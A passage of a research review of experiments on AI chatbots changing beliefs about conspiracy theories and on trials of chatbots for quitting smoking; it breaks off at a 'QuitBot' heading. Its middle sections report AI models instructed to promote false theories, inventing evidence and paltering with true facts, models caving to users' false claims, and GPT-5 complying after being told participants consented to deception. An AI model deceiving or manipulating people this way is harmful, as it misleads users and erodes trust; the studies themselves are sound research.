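Decades of investigation have produced good answers to conspiracy theories about the moon landings or 9/11, but in the week after a shooting there may be almost no good answers to theories about it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of two shootings: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within a week of the attempt on Trump, half of Americans had heard that it was staged.

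Participants who suspected a conspiracy (472 after the Trump shooting and 1,042 after Kirk's death) discussed it with a version of Google's Gemini, read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, or debated cats and dogs with the AI.

| Extra fall in belief after the debunking conversation | Trump shooting | Kirk assassination |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the cats-and-dogs chat | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
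| Compared with the list of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

These effects are a little over half the size of the one in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, although the studies used different models. The list did little, so having the facts available wasn't enough. In the conversations about the Trump shooting, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked open questions and told people to look for credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the AI argued much as it does about 9/11. These strategies weren't randomly assigned, so they may not be what changed people's minds.

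It is also harder to say that people ended up better informed. Participants rated how far they believed that "hidden or undisclosed factors" lay behind the shooting, and the conversations reduced this belief by about 7.6 points on a 100-point scale in both experiments. When a gunman's motives are unknown, thinking that something remains undisclosed is hardly a mistake. Costello, Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies. A chatbot instructed to talk people out of every suspicion would mislead them in those cases, whatever its deployer intended.

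Models can also be out of date. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly told people that nobody had murdered him. Only seven of those people were among the believers in the main analysis, so the errors barely affected the results. But a public service that made the same error after an assassination could start a new conspiracy theory.

In the follow-ups, the researchers asked about later events, so the results don't show whether the original suspicions came back. Two months later, when another man was charged with trying to kill Trump, people who had been through the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden, with odds about half those in the other groups. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan and found no such benefit. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower,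 but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

### Beliefs tied to prejudice

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test in another way, because they are centuries old and tied to dislike of a group. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the experiment it describes in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Each of the 1,224 participants endorsed at least one of six such theories and wrote down what they believed and why.

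Some participants then talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk their belief. Others talked to it about working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no argument against it. This third condition is useful because people often respond to prejudice by labelling a belief as dangerous, which takes almost no effort.

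The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief compared with the control conditions. People who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably, so correcting a factual claim affected a broader attitude. This is encouraging, but reporting a warmer feeling in an online survey is easier than treating people differently.

### Comparing effects across studies

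The debunking effects range from 0.37 and 0.38 standard deviations (SD) for the two shootings to 0.79 and 1.15 SD in the 2024 study. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, a 13-point effect was equal to 0.88 SD.

Some of the spread in effect sizes comes from dividing the change in belief by the standard deviation (SD). *Just the Facts* counted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so the starting answers were close together and the SD was only about 15 points, which makes the standardized effect larger. For anyone planning a service, the change in points and the share of people who stop believing are easier to interpret.

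### Do people just say what the researchers want?

After three rounds of argument, participants can easily guess what the researchers hope to see, and some may lower their belief ratings to be polite. Costello, Rabb and colleagues reply that earlier work found little sign of this in anonymous online studies. The effect in the 2024 study was also still present after two months, which counts against this explanation.

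The no-facts version is better evidence that people weren't just being polite. The chatbot still told them their theory was false and tried to talk them out of it, so the polite response was just as obvious, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. If people were playing along, telling them the aim in advance should also have increased the effect, and it didn't.

None of these experiments shows that people behave differently afterwards. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no effect on support for political violence, though support was already so low that it had little room to fall. Trials of vaccination chatbots are a better place to look for changes in behaviour.

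### Would committed believers take part?

The participants in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. This matters because people who have spent years on a theory might refuse to discuss it with a machine. Belief fell even among those who were most certain. Among people who called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world, it fell by 8 points across the versions of the conversation that used evidence. The conversation also reduced belief by about 7 points among people who said that most or all of those close to them shared it.

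But the participants were online volunteers, and 56% had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults. They were also paid to finish, yet 32 people left the debunking conversation about the Trump shooting, while only 3 left the chat about cats and dogs, which had about half as many participants. The researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged, so the departures don't inflate the result. But they suggest that more people might leave if they weren't paid to stay, and Costello, Rabb and colleagues call getting people to engage with an AI about conspiracies "a substantial challenge".

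## Experiments in which the same AI argues for truth and for falsehood

The debunking experiments leave open whether the evidence changed people's minds because it was true or only because it sounded convincing. If truth itself helps, chatbots should tend to leave people better informed, even if some of their operators want to mislead; otherwise, a chatbot's effect depends on whoever writes its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The AI argued against a conspiracy theory with some participants and promoted one to the others.

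### Starting from uncertainty

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model checked that the answer sounded uncertain, and people who had described a firm belief got one more try. Participants then rated the theory from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each remaining participant to an AI that argued for or against the theory. Participants could send the AI up to ten messages.

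The researchers wanted unsure people because they can move either way, whereas firm believers have little room to move up the scale and firm sceptics have little room to move down. With unsure people and random assignment, the AI argues in both directions with the same kind of person, starting from about the same place. If it had instead debunked theories with believers and promoted them to sceptics, other differences between the two groups could have made one of them easier to persuade. However, the results may not apply to people who have already made up their minds.

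The participants were unsure about their theories, but an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. An AI that argued against a theory was therefore nearly always arguing for the truth.

There was no control group that chatted about something else, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups. But if people's belief would have fallen by one point anyway, the results understate the effect of promoting a theory by one point and overstate that of debunking by the same amount, so the comparison between them is off by two points.

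### When the AI may lie

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o with its safeguards in place and again allowed it to lie. When instructed to promote the theory, the model tried to do so in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards, and it was about as persuasive.

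| Model and instructions | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to lie | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to lie | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

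The last two columns count claims that a model with web search rated below 40 out of 100 for accuracy. A typical conversation contained about a dozen checkable claims relevant to the theory, so even when the standard model was free to lie in promoting a theory, only about three of its claims were false.

One participant was unsure whether the government uses chemtrails, chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. The standard GPT-4o endorsed the theory and made up evidence for it. The participant's belief rating rose from 49 to 99, and by the end they were writing about the need to stand up to people in power. This case was extreme, as the average rise was about 12 points.

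Very large changes in belief were more common when the AI debunked the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the theory promoted. Promotion tended to convince people that the theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to drop it almost completely. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, though they say this needs more research.

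Part of this difference may come from the scale. The average starting belief was 55, which left 55 points to fall and only 45 to rise. The researchers also hadn't planned to test for this difference and noticed it after seeing the data.

The effects also spread to conspiracy theories that had not been mentioned. People who had heard one theory promoted became slightly more inclined to believe others, and those who had heard one debunked became slightly less inclined to.

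People liked the AI better when it was promoting the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking AI, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more in the group that the AI had misled. Results with the standard GPT-4o were similar, although the difference in trust was small enough to be due to chance.

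These ratings may reflect what each AI had to say more than how well it argued. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgement while the other AI agreed with it. A conspiracy theory is also more surprising than the official account. Whatever the reason, a company could not rely on user ratings to find out whether its chatbot was misleading people.

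### Correcting the damage

The researchers could not ethically leave people misled, so after the final questions they told everyone in the promotion groups that the AI might have given them false information, and checked that they had understood. Each person then talked to another AI, which had read the whole earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims in it one by one.

This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below the start. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 finished at 10.

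This correction came within minutes, addressed the exact claims participants had heard, and came with an official statement that the AI had been misleading them. That statement also made it obvious which answer the researchers now wanted. People misled by a chatbot in ordinary life are unlikely to get such a correction. They may not see a rebuttal until months later, if at all, and it may not address the claim that convinced them.

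Because everyone got a correction straight away, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. In earlier work, the effects of debunking were still present after two months, but there is no comparable figure for promotion. Nobody in the debunking group went on to talk to an AI that argued for the theory, so it is also unclear whether accurate beliefs would have held up any better than false ones did.

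### Telling the model to be truthful

The third experiment, with 818 people, added a simple truth constraint to the standard GPT-4o's instructions. Whichever side it argued, it had to persuade using only accurate arguments, without lying or inventing evidence, even if the theory it was promoting was false.

Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. Promoting a theory raised belief by 4.55 points (confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6), about 60% less than without the instruction. The share of false claims in those conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. GPT-4o could evidently avoid most of its false claims when told to, so they weren't simply mistakes.

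The average rise of 4.55 points combines two different kinds of conversation. An earlier version of Costello and colleagues' paper, with slightly different figures, reports that under the truth constraint the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by promoting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so the other 85% must have raised it by about 8 points for the average to be a rise of nearly 5.

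The truth constraint sometimes led a model that was told to promote a theory to debunk it instead, and it weakened the promotion that remained. Comparing this remaining promotion with all debunking would be unfair, because the theories the model still promoted may have been more plausible. The researchers therefore also compared the two directions using only theories that the model would argue either way. Debunking was then ahead by 3.2 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1), a real advantage but a much smaller one than the headline figures imply.

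A health service could add this instruction to its own chatbot at almost no cost, and this evidence suggests the chatbot would lose little persuasive power. But someone who wants to mislead people would leave it out. Protecting people from a dishonest deployer would therefore require the company that makes the model to train the same tendency into it. Costello and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as a safeguard against determined misuse.

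### True claims and a false conclusion

A truthful AI still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. One reason is paltering, or misleading people with true statements. An AI that can't invent evidence can still pick out suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true statements side by side so that they seem connected.

Suppose such an AI is promoting the chemtrails theory. It could say that the CIA once drugged people without their knowledge in experiments on controlling behaviour, that the US Army sprayed a chemical over St Louis in the 1950s without telling residents what it was, and that aircraft today release particles into clouds to make rain. These statements are all true, but they are not about the white trails behind airliners, which form when water vapour from the engines freezes.

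A fact-checker who checks these statements one at a time will pass all of them, because the error is in the conclusion they suggest together. Choosing which facts to mention can mislead in the same way. If a hundred facts bear on a question and ninety of them count against a theory, an AI that mentions only the other ten has said nothing false. A listener who takes those ten to be a fair sample will reason sensibly to the wrong conclusion.

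The earlier version of the paper has some evidence that promotion doesn't depend on false claims. In the most accurate quarter of promoting conversations, belief still rose 9.7 points with the standard model and 8.2 points under the truth constraint. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment itself because accuracy was not randomly assigned. For example, a theory about a real cover-up gives an AI more true things to say and may also be easier to believe. Because about 6% of claims under the truth constraint were still false, paltering may not account for all of the remaining effect.

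A stricter instruction might require the model to leave people with an accurate picture, not just to make accurate statements. But a model that followed it would have to refuse to promote a false theory.

### Which models refuse?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Costello and colleagues used four newer models with their normal safeguards in the fourth experiment: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. The instructions again allowed lying. Only GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories. Across the four models combined, the researchers again found no consistent advantage for truth in the average change of belief.

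GPT-5.2 is from the same company as GPT-4o, which had complied almost every time, so a developer can evidently produce a capable model that won't do this. But the result doesn't show which part of GPT-5.2's training was responsible, and the results for the other three models show that more capable models don't automatically have such safeguards. The companies released all four models between July 2025 and February 2026 and have since replaced them, so their current models may behave differently.

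Later tests of chatbots on related questions have had mixed results. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested eventually gave up an accurate answer about the climate after the user objected.

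Neither test involved instructions to mislead anyone or measured what users came to believe. But they do point to a different risk, that a model could refuse to promote a falsehood for a dishonest deployer and still agree with one that the user states. A parent who keeps insisting that a vaccine is dangerous might get the chatbot to agree, even though nobody set out to mislead her.

### What people would post

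Conspiracy theories also do harm by spreading from person to person, so Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts. Truth had a clear advantage on this measure. The posts improved greatly when the AI debunked a theory but changed little when it promoted one.

This result seems odd at first, because the two kinds of conversation changed private belief by similar amounts. One possible explanation is that people want to protect their reputations. Someone whose belief in a theory about the moon landings has risen from 55 to 67 thinks it is probably true but may not want friends and colleagues to know, while someone whose belief has fallen from 55 to 43 has nothing embarrassing to hide and may have a good fact to pass on. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

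If the pattern holds outside the experiment, a chatbot that misleads people would do less damage than its effect on belief suggests, because the people it misled would pass on little of what they had heard. But these were mock posts, so nobody risked an argument or gained any followers. People also talk in private groups, where they may risk less by repeating a rumour they half believe. And a father who has come to doubt a vaccine can decide not to book the appointment without posting anything.

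### Advisers that are always wrong

The conspiracy experiments gave each person one conversation with an AI they had not used before. In ordinary life, people go back to the same chatbot and might learn to ignore it if it keeps misleading them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether they do.

Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. The questions were designed to be tricky. One was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. (The answer is day nine, not day five.) Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, which was told to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to say false things. On the first four questions the adviser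 was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

The third of the four experiments was the hardest test for the AI. About half of the 420 participants discussed the questions with GPT-4.5, while the rest saw only a one-line hint. The fifth question was the one each person was most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI had to talk them out of their correct answer. The table shows how often it succeeded in conversation.

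| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Participants never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers learned to discount an AI that kept getting things wrong. People who didn't see them did not learn this, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Even after being wrong every time, the AI still talked almost half of them out of an answer they were sure of.

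Feedback also has a drawback, as the 67% shows. People who had seen the AI be right four times were much easier to mislead on the fifth question. A fraudulent financial adviser could exploit this by giving good advice on small matters before bad advice on a large one.

Trust also seems to start high and then fall, instead of building up as the AI proves itself. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, the AI persuaded people about 90% of the time on questions they were unsure about, whatever its record. Chatbots' conversational style may be part of the reason. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if what it tells them is wrong.

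Participants who did notice that the adviser was often wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, they were about as likely to attribute its errors to honest mistakes as to instructions to mislead them. The difference matters because an AI that makes honest mistakes is still worth consulting on easier questions, while one instructed to mislead isn't worth consulting at all.

Most health advice comes without quick feedback. A smoker who follows bad advice about nicotine patches and relapses a month later won't know whether to blame the advice, the patches or a stressful week at work. Parents who skip a vaccination on a chatbot's advice will usually see no harm, which they may take as proof that the chatbot was right.

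The numbers are probably too high to apply elsewhere. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students with nothing at stake, and trick questions are unusually easy to argue about because the wrong answer is often the intuitive one.

### Truth and confidence

Jones and colleagues also pooled conversations from all four experiments to see whether the AI was more persuasive when it was right. They used only each person's first and last conversations, where the truth of the AI's answer didn't depend on its record. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Nearly all of that difference came from people who were already confident.

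| Predicted chance that the AI changes the person's answer | Person is 50% confident | Person is 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Person is wrong and the AI argues for the right answer | 83% | 77% |
| Person is right and the AI argues for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |

When people are 50% confident, the AI has an advantage of about one percentage point when it argues for the truth rather than a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the advantage is about 17 points. Confident people who are right probably know something about the subject, which helps them spot what is wrong with the AI's argument, while those who are wrong seem to have less knowledge to use against it.

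This helps explain why Costello and colleagues found no advantage for truth on average. On Jones and colleagues' scale, 0% means "no idea" and 100% means "certain". A rating of 75 on the conspiracy scale is halfway between "uncertain" and "definitely true", so it corresponds to about 50% confidence. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments was therefore at or below the confidence level at which truth made almost no difference in the quiz. Costello and colleagues made the two directions comparable by choosing people who were unsure, but this excluded the people for whom truth might have mattered most. The two sets of results are only roughly comparable, because knowing some physics protects people from a false claim about balloons better than a general dislike of conspiracy theories protects them from a false claim about 9/11.

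Some of truth's advantage arose because GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, sometimes gave up defending its assigned answer. Across all four experiments, the AI gave up in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for a right one. On the sourdough question, it gave up more than half the time when defending the wrong answer. Without the conversations in which the AI gave up, the overall advantage for truth was no longer quite statistically significant, although the link with confidence became stronger.

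This resembles what happened under the truth constraint, when GPT-4o began by promoting a theory and then changed its position. In both cases the AI had more trouble defending a falsehood. That protection may not last. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never gave up in 702 conversations. This may be partly because Jones and colleagues had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble, but they think GPT-5 may also be better at following its instructions. If so, models that follow instructions more reliably will also mislead people more reliably when told to, unless their developers train them to refuse.

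GPT-5's behaviour also makes GPT-5.2's refusals less reassuring. After being told in its instructions that participants had agreed to some temporary deception, GPT-5 argued for false answers about physics and never abandoned the task. A model trained to recognise conspiracy theories as a dangerous subject may still mislead people about compound interest or a drug's side effects.

Human persuaders seem to lose more of their persuasiveness than AI does when they argue for something false, because an ordinary person soon runs out of things to say and a language model doesn't. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human participants who had the same instructions to persuade. On the last question, the humans succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. GPT-5's smaller drop could be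 due to chance, but it fits with the quiz in which Claude's lead over paid human persuaders was largest when it argued for wrong answers.

False claims can also support a true conclusion. When the humans argued for the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained at least one false statement, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. One person told their partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A fact-checker judging each claim would have marked these people down, even though they were leading their partners to the right answer, and would have passed the AI that misled people with true statements.

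Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is harder to check for than lying. When two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of conversations, they agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature they coded. This difficulty hardly mattered in these experiments, because persuaders defending a wrong answer usually made false statements too. Only 1.4% of all conversations contained misleading statements without false ones. It matters more when persuaders are constrained to tell the truth, because the deception that remains is paltering.

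When the AI is free to lie, arguing for the truth does not reliably change undecided people's beliefs more, on average, than arguing for falsehood. Truth has a modest advantage when the AI has to stick to accurate claims, and a larger one in what people are willing to post. People who already know the right answer are somewhat protected, but much less than they might expect. The most exposed people are undecided and have little knowledge to check the AI's answers against, such as first-time parents deciding about a vaccine, and they are also the people a health chatbot can help most.

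## Trials of chatbots for quitting smoking

About 70% of smokers in the United States want to quit, according to *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025). The main difficulty for these smokers is acting on that goal, so the test of a quitting chatbot is whether they stop smoking.

### How counsellors help people quit

Many stop-smoking services follow the 5As: ask about the person's smoking and earlier attempts to quit, advise them to stop, assess whether they are ready, assist with a plan, and arrange a follow-up. For people who aren't ready, the American guideline suggests discussing why quitting would matter to them, the risks of smoking, the rewards of stopping and whatever stands in the way (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *ChatGPT-4's Consistency, Specificity, and Inclusion of Behavior Change Techniques*). The counsellor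 returns to these subjects at later meetings.

The plan usually starts with a quit date in the next week or two. The counsellor helps the smoker work out what sets off her cravings and what she could do instead of smoking, such as breathing slowly, keeping her hands busy or drinking her coffee somewhere new. Medication can weaken the cravings. Nicotine patches and gum, for example, replace some of the nicotine from cigarettes without the smoke. After the quit date, the main task is preventing relapse. This includes deciding beforehand how to respond to a lapse, so that one cigarette at a wedding doesn't lead to a packet the next day.

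All this is hard to fit into one conversation. Abroms and colleagues cite official US guidance that quit rates rise with the number of counselling sessions. Software could help because it can hold many short conversations at any hour.

### Drawing out reasons and supplying arguments

Counsellors often use motivational interviewing, a method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. In the invented exchange below, a woman who smokes fifteen cigarettes a day contacts a quitting service. The last column shows what a counsellor who relied on arguments might have said instead.

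| The smoker says that | The motivational interviewer | Technique | A counsellor who argues |
|---|---|---|---|
| cigarettes are her only break at work | asks what she gets from those breaks | Open question | explains that nicotine withdrawal causes some of her stress |
| she gets ten minutes' peace, but her son has noticed the smell | says it seems to bother her that he has noticed | Reflection | warns her that smokers' children are more likely to smoke |
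| it does, and she once stopped for three weeks because of him | says that three weeks took determination | Affirmation | tells her that most attempts fail |
| she is about 6 out of 10 ready to try again | asks why she chose 6 and not 3 | Scaling question | lists what she would gain by quitting now |
| she is tired of hiding it from him but dreads the cravings | repeats both points and asks if she would like to hear about patches | Summary, then asking permission | describes how patches work |

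Even if the arguing counsellor is right every time, each reply invites an objection, and the woman could end up defending her smoking. Tomaino's experiments suggested that people who argue back remind themselves why they hold their view. Motivational interviewing tries to use the same process to encourage quitting, by getting the smoker to make the case for it.

Motivational interviewing is very different from what made AI persuasive in political conversations, where the most successful chatbots made dozens of factual claims. A good motivational interview may contain almost none, so the political results are a poor guide to how well a chatbot would do as a counsellor. Facts may still be useful to smokers, and the interviewer in the example explains patches once the woman has said that she wants to know about them.

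The question a chatbot asks can affect which reasons a smoker gives. Asking why she chose 6 and not 3 invites reasons for quitting, while asking why she didn't choose 9 would invite reasons to carry on smoking. A tobacco company's chatbot could ask the second question without saying anything false.

### What counts as having quit

Trial participants may say they have quit when they haven't, to avoid disappointing whoever helped them. Researchers therefore test participants' breath for carbon monoxide, which stays in the body for about a day after smoking, or their saliva for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine and takes several days to clear. A person who smoked two days ago can pass the breath test, and a person who has quit but wears a nicotine patch can fail the saliva test.

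*Behavior Change Techniques Associated With Abstinence in a Chat-Based Smoking Cessation Intervention* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls verified abstinence at six months the gold standard. Many people stop for a week or a month and then relapse, so early results can make a programme look much more effective than it is. Following everyone for several years would be better, but it costs more and loses more participants.

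A trial's conclusion can depend on whether abstinence is self-reported or confirmed by a test. *Instant messaging-delivered brief motivational interviewing for noncommunicable disease patients* reports a trial among smokers who had no intention of quitting, with 364 people in each group. After a year, 36 people in the group that received the messages said they had not smoked for a week, compared with 27 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Tests confirmed abstinence in only 15 and 5 of them, respectively, a statistically significant difference.

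Researchers also have to decide how to count participants who stop responding. They usually count them as smokers, on the grounds that people who have relapsed are less likely to reply. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults* gives results with and without this rule for an app called Smart-T and a comparison app.

| Abstinent for 7 days, at 26 weeks | Smart-T | Comparison app |
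|---|---|---|
| Missing participants counted as smokers | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| Missing participants left out | 23.1% | 14.3% |

Both rows include the same 37 people in the Smart-T group who had quit. Leaving out the missing participants raises both groups' quit rates but barely changes the ratio between them, because a similar share of each group was missing.

Missing samples can affect whether a trial's result is statistically significant. *Automated Tobacco Cessation Intervention for Parents in Pediatric Primary Care* describes a trial in which 89 parents who were offered help and 69 in the comparison group said they had quit smoking, but fewer than half of them in each group sent in a sample. Tests confirmed only 34 and 26 quitters, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference would have been significant if 8 of the 49 parents in the first group who sent no sample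 had been counted as non-smokers, with no change in the comparison group.

Counting people who don't answer the final survey as smokers can favour a chatbot that is only better at keeping in touch, even though the method seems cautious. Suppose that 100 people in every 1,000 quit, with or without the chatbot. If 80 of the quitters with a chatbot answer the survey and only 50 of those without one do, the recorded quit rates will be 8% and 5%, although the true rate is 10% in both groups.

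### How much human support adds

A British trial published in October 2026 provides a benchmark for human support. Katie Myers Smith, Peter Hajek and colleagues randomly assigned 1,170 adult smokers to three groups and checked their breath for carbon monoxide at 6 and 12 months, as described by Farsalinos (2026) in *E-Cigarettes*. Among people who received an e-cigarette starter kit, 21.1% of those who also had telephone counselling quit smoking, compared with 11.3% of those who did not.

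The number needed to treat (NNT) is the number of people a service has to offer something to for one more of them to benefit:

NNT = 1 ÷ (share who quit with the support − share who quit without it)

About ten smokers with a starter kit would need telephone counselling for one more to quit, since 1 ÷ (0.211 − 0.113) = 1 ÷ 0.098, or about 10. Of those ten, roughly one would have quit anyway, one quits because of the counselling, and eight go on smoking. If the trial's three groups were about equal in size, the true number needed could plausibly be from 7 to 21.

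This benchmark measures what counselling adds to an e-cigarette, and counselling may add more or less for people using patches or nothing. The breath test doesn't detect vaping, so a woman who wanted to be free of nicotine altogether, like the one in the earlier thought experiment, could count as a success in this trial without reaching her goal.

The NNT is often more informative than a ratio. Messaging smokers who had no intention of quitting tripled the verified quit rate, but from such a low level that the service would have to message about 36 people to produce one more ex-smoker. The table compares that trial with the British one and with a relapse-prevention trial reported in *Mobile Chat Messaging for Smoking Relapse Prevention* (Luk, Su and colleagues, 2026).

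| Participants | Support tested | Quit with it | Quit without it | NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with an e-cigarette starter kit | Telephone counselling | 21.1% | 11.3% | 10 |
| People who had stopped smoking 3 to 30 days earlier | Messages from a counsellor, plus a chatbot | 45.9% | 35.5% | 10 |
| Smokers with no intention of quitting | Motivational interviewing by message | 4.1% | 1.4% | 36 |

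Luk and colleagues' trial is among the best evidence that support by chat can produce lasting abstinence. They recruited 590 people at two clinics in Hong Kong, verified abstinence at six months and kept in touch with 98% of the participants. Everyone had the clinics' usual treatment, and the comparison group also got eight text messages of general advice. But the chat support came from both a live counsellor and a chatbot, so the result doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed anything.

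A chatbot could be worth offering even if it helped a much smaller share of its users than a counsellor does, provided there is evidence that it helps at all. If it raised the quit rate by 2 percentage points, 50 people would have to use it for one more to quit (an NNT of 50), but 50 automated conversations might cost less than one course of telephone counselling.

### Which counselling techniques go with quitting

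Li and colleagues studied the messages from an earlier Hong Kong trial to see which techniques predicted success. Human counsellors held all the conversations on WhatsApp, only during office hours. In 2017 the researchers had assigned 624 smokers to three months of this support, which raised verified quit rates compared with brief advice alone. But only 230 of the 624 ever messaged the counsellor. At six months, 17.4% of those 230 had verifiably quit, compared with 3.3% of the others, so the rate for all 624 was about 8.5%.

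Two researchers read each of the 230 conversations and marked which of 43 standard techniques the counsellor had used. Li and colleagues then used four machine-learning methods to find the techniques that best predicted verified abstinence, and kept those identified by at least three of the methods.

| Technique | Conversations that included it | Chance of having quit at six months, compared with conversations without it |
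|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the person for having stopped | 31 | 6.0 times |
| Explaining withdrawal symptoms | 24 | 2.7 times |
| Explaining the consequences of smoking and quitting | 28 | 2.9 times |

These ratios take account of differences in age, dependence, intention to quit and some other characteristics. Even so, the first is probably weak evidence about what causes people to quit. The rewards included praise and money, and a counsellor can only congratulate someone on stopping after they have stopped. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Withdrawal symptoms may pose a similar problem, because people are most likely to ask about them once they have begun to quit.

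The analysis also couldn't test reflective listening, the core of motivational interviewing, because the counsellors used it in all 230 conversations, leaving none without it for comparison. Its absence from the table is therefore not evidence against it. Researchers would have to assign techniques at random to find out which ones work, and that would be easier with a chatbot than with counsellors, who adapt to each person.

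### Chatbots with replies written in advance

The largest chatbot trial predates large language models. Perski and colleagues (2019) added a chatbot to an existing quitting app called Smoke Free and compared the app with and without it. The trial had 57,214 participants, according to Yousefi, Naye and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction*. In chatbots of this kind, people write the replies in advance and the software follows rules to choose among them.

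People who had the chatbot used the app more, and *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes* reports that their odds of abstinence after one month were 2.44 times as high. Their quit rate was less than 2.44 times as high. If 5% quit without the chatbot, the odds ratio implies that about 11% quit with it, and if 30% quit without it, about 51% quit with it.

The trial was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for its result. Abroms and colleagues call it the largest and best designed of the early chatbot trials. Its main weakness is that it measured abstinence after only one month and without a biological test. The chatbot also increased engagement, and people who keep opening an app may be more likely to answer its questions about smoking. If so, counting everyone who didn't answer as a smoker would exaggerate the benefit.

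There is less evidence on longer-term results. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* (Liu, Calle and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that pooled five trials of conversational programs with 58,796 participants. Quit rates at six months were 1.29 times as high with the programs (confidence interval 1.13 to 1.46). Judging by the total, nearly all of the participants seem to have come from the Smoke Free trial. That trial reported results at one month, so the six-month estimate is probably based on far fewer people.

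Ordinary text messages are an effective alternative to chatbots. *Effect of mobile interventions with nicotine replacement therapy sampling* cites a Cochrane review of 13 trials in which text-message programmes raised quit rates at six months or later to 1.54 times those with minimal support. This doesn't show that texts work better than chatbots, because trials often compared chatbots with more than minimal support. For instance, *Effectiveness of a Conversational Chatbot (Dejal@bot) for the Adult Population* describes a trial in Madrid that compared a chatbot with the usual care smokers get from their own doctor or nurse.

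### QuitBot

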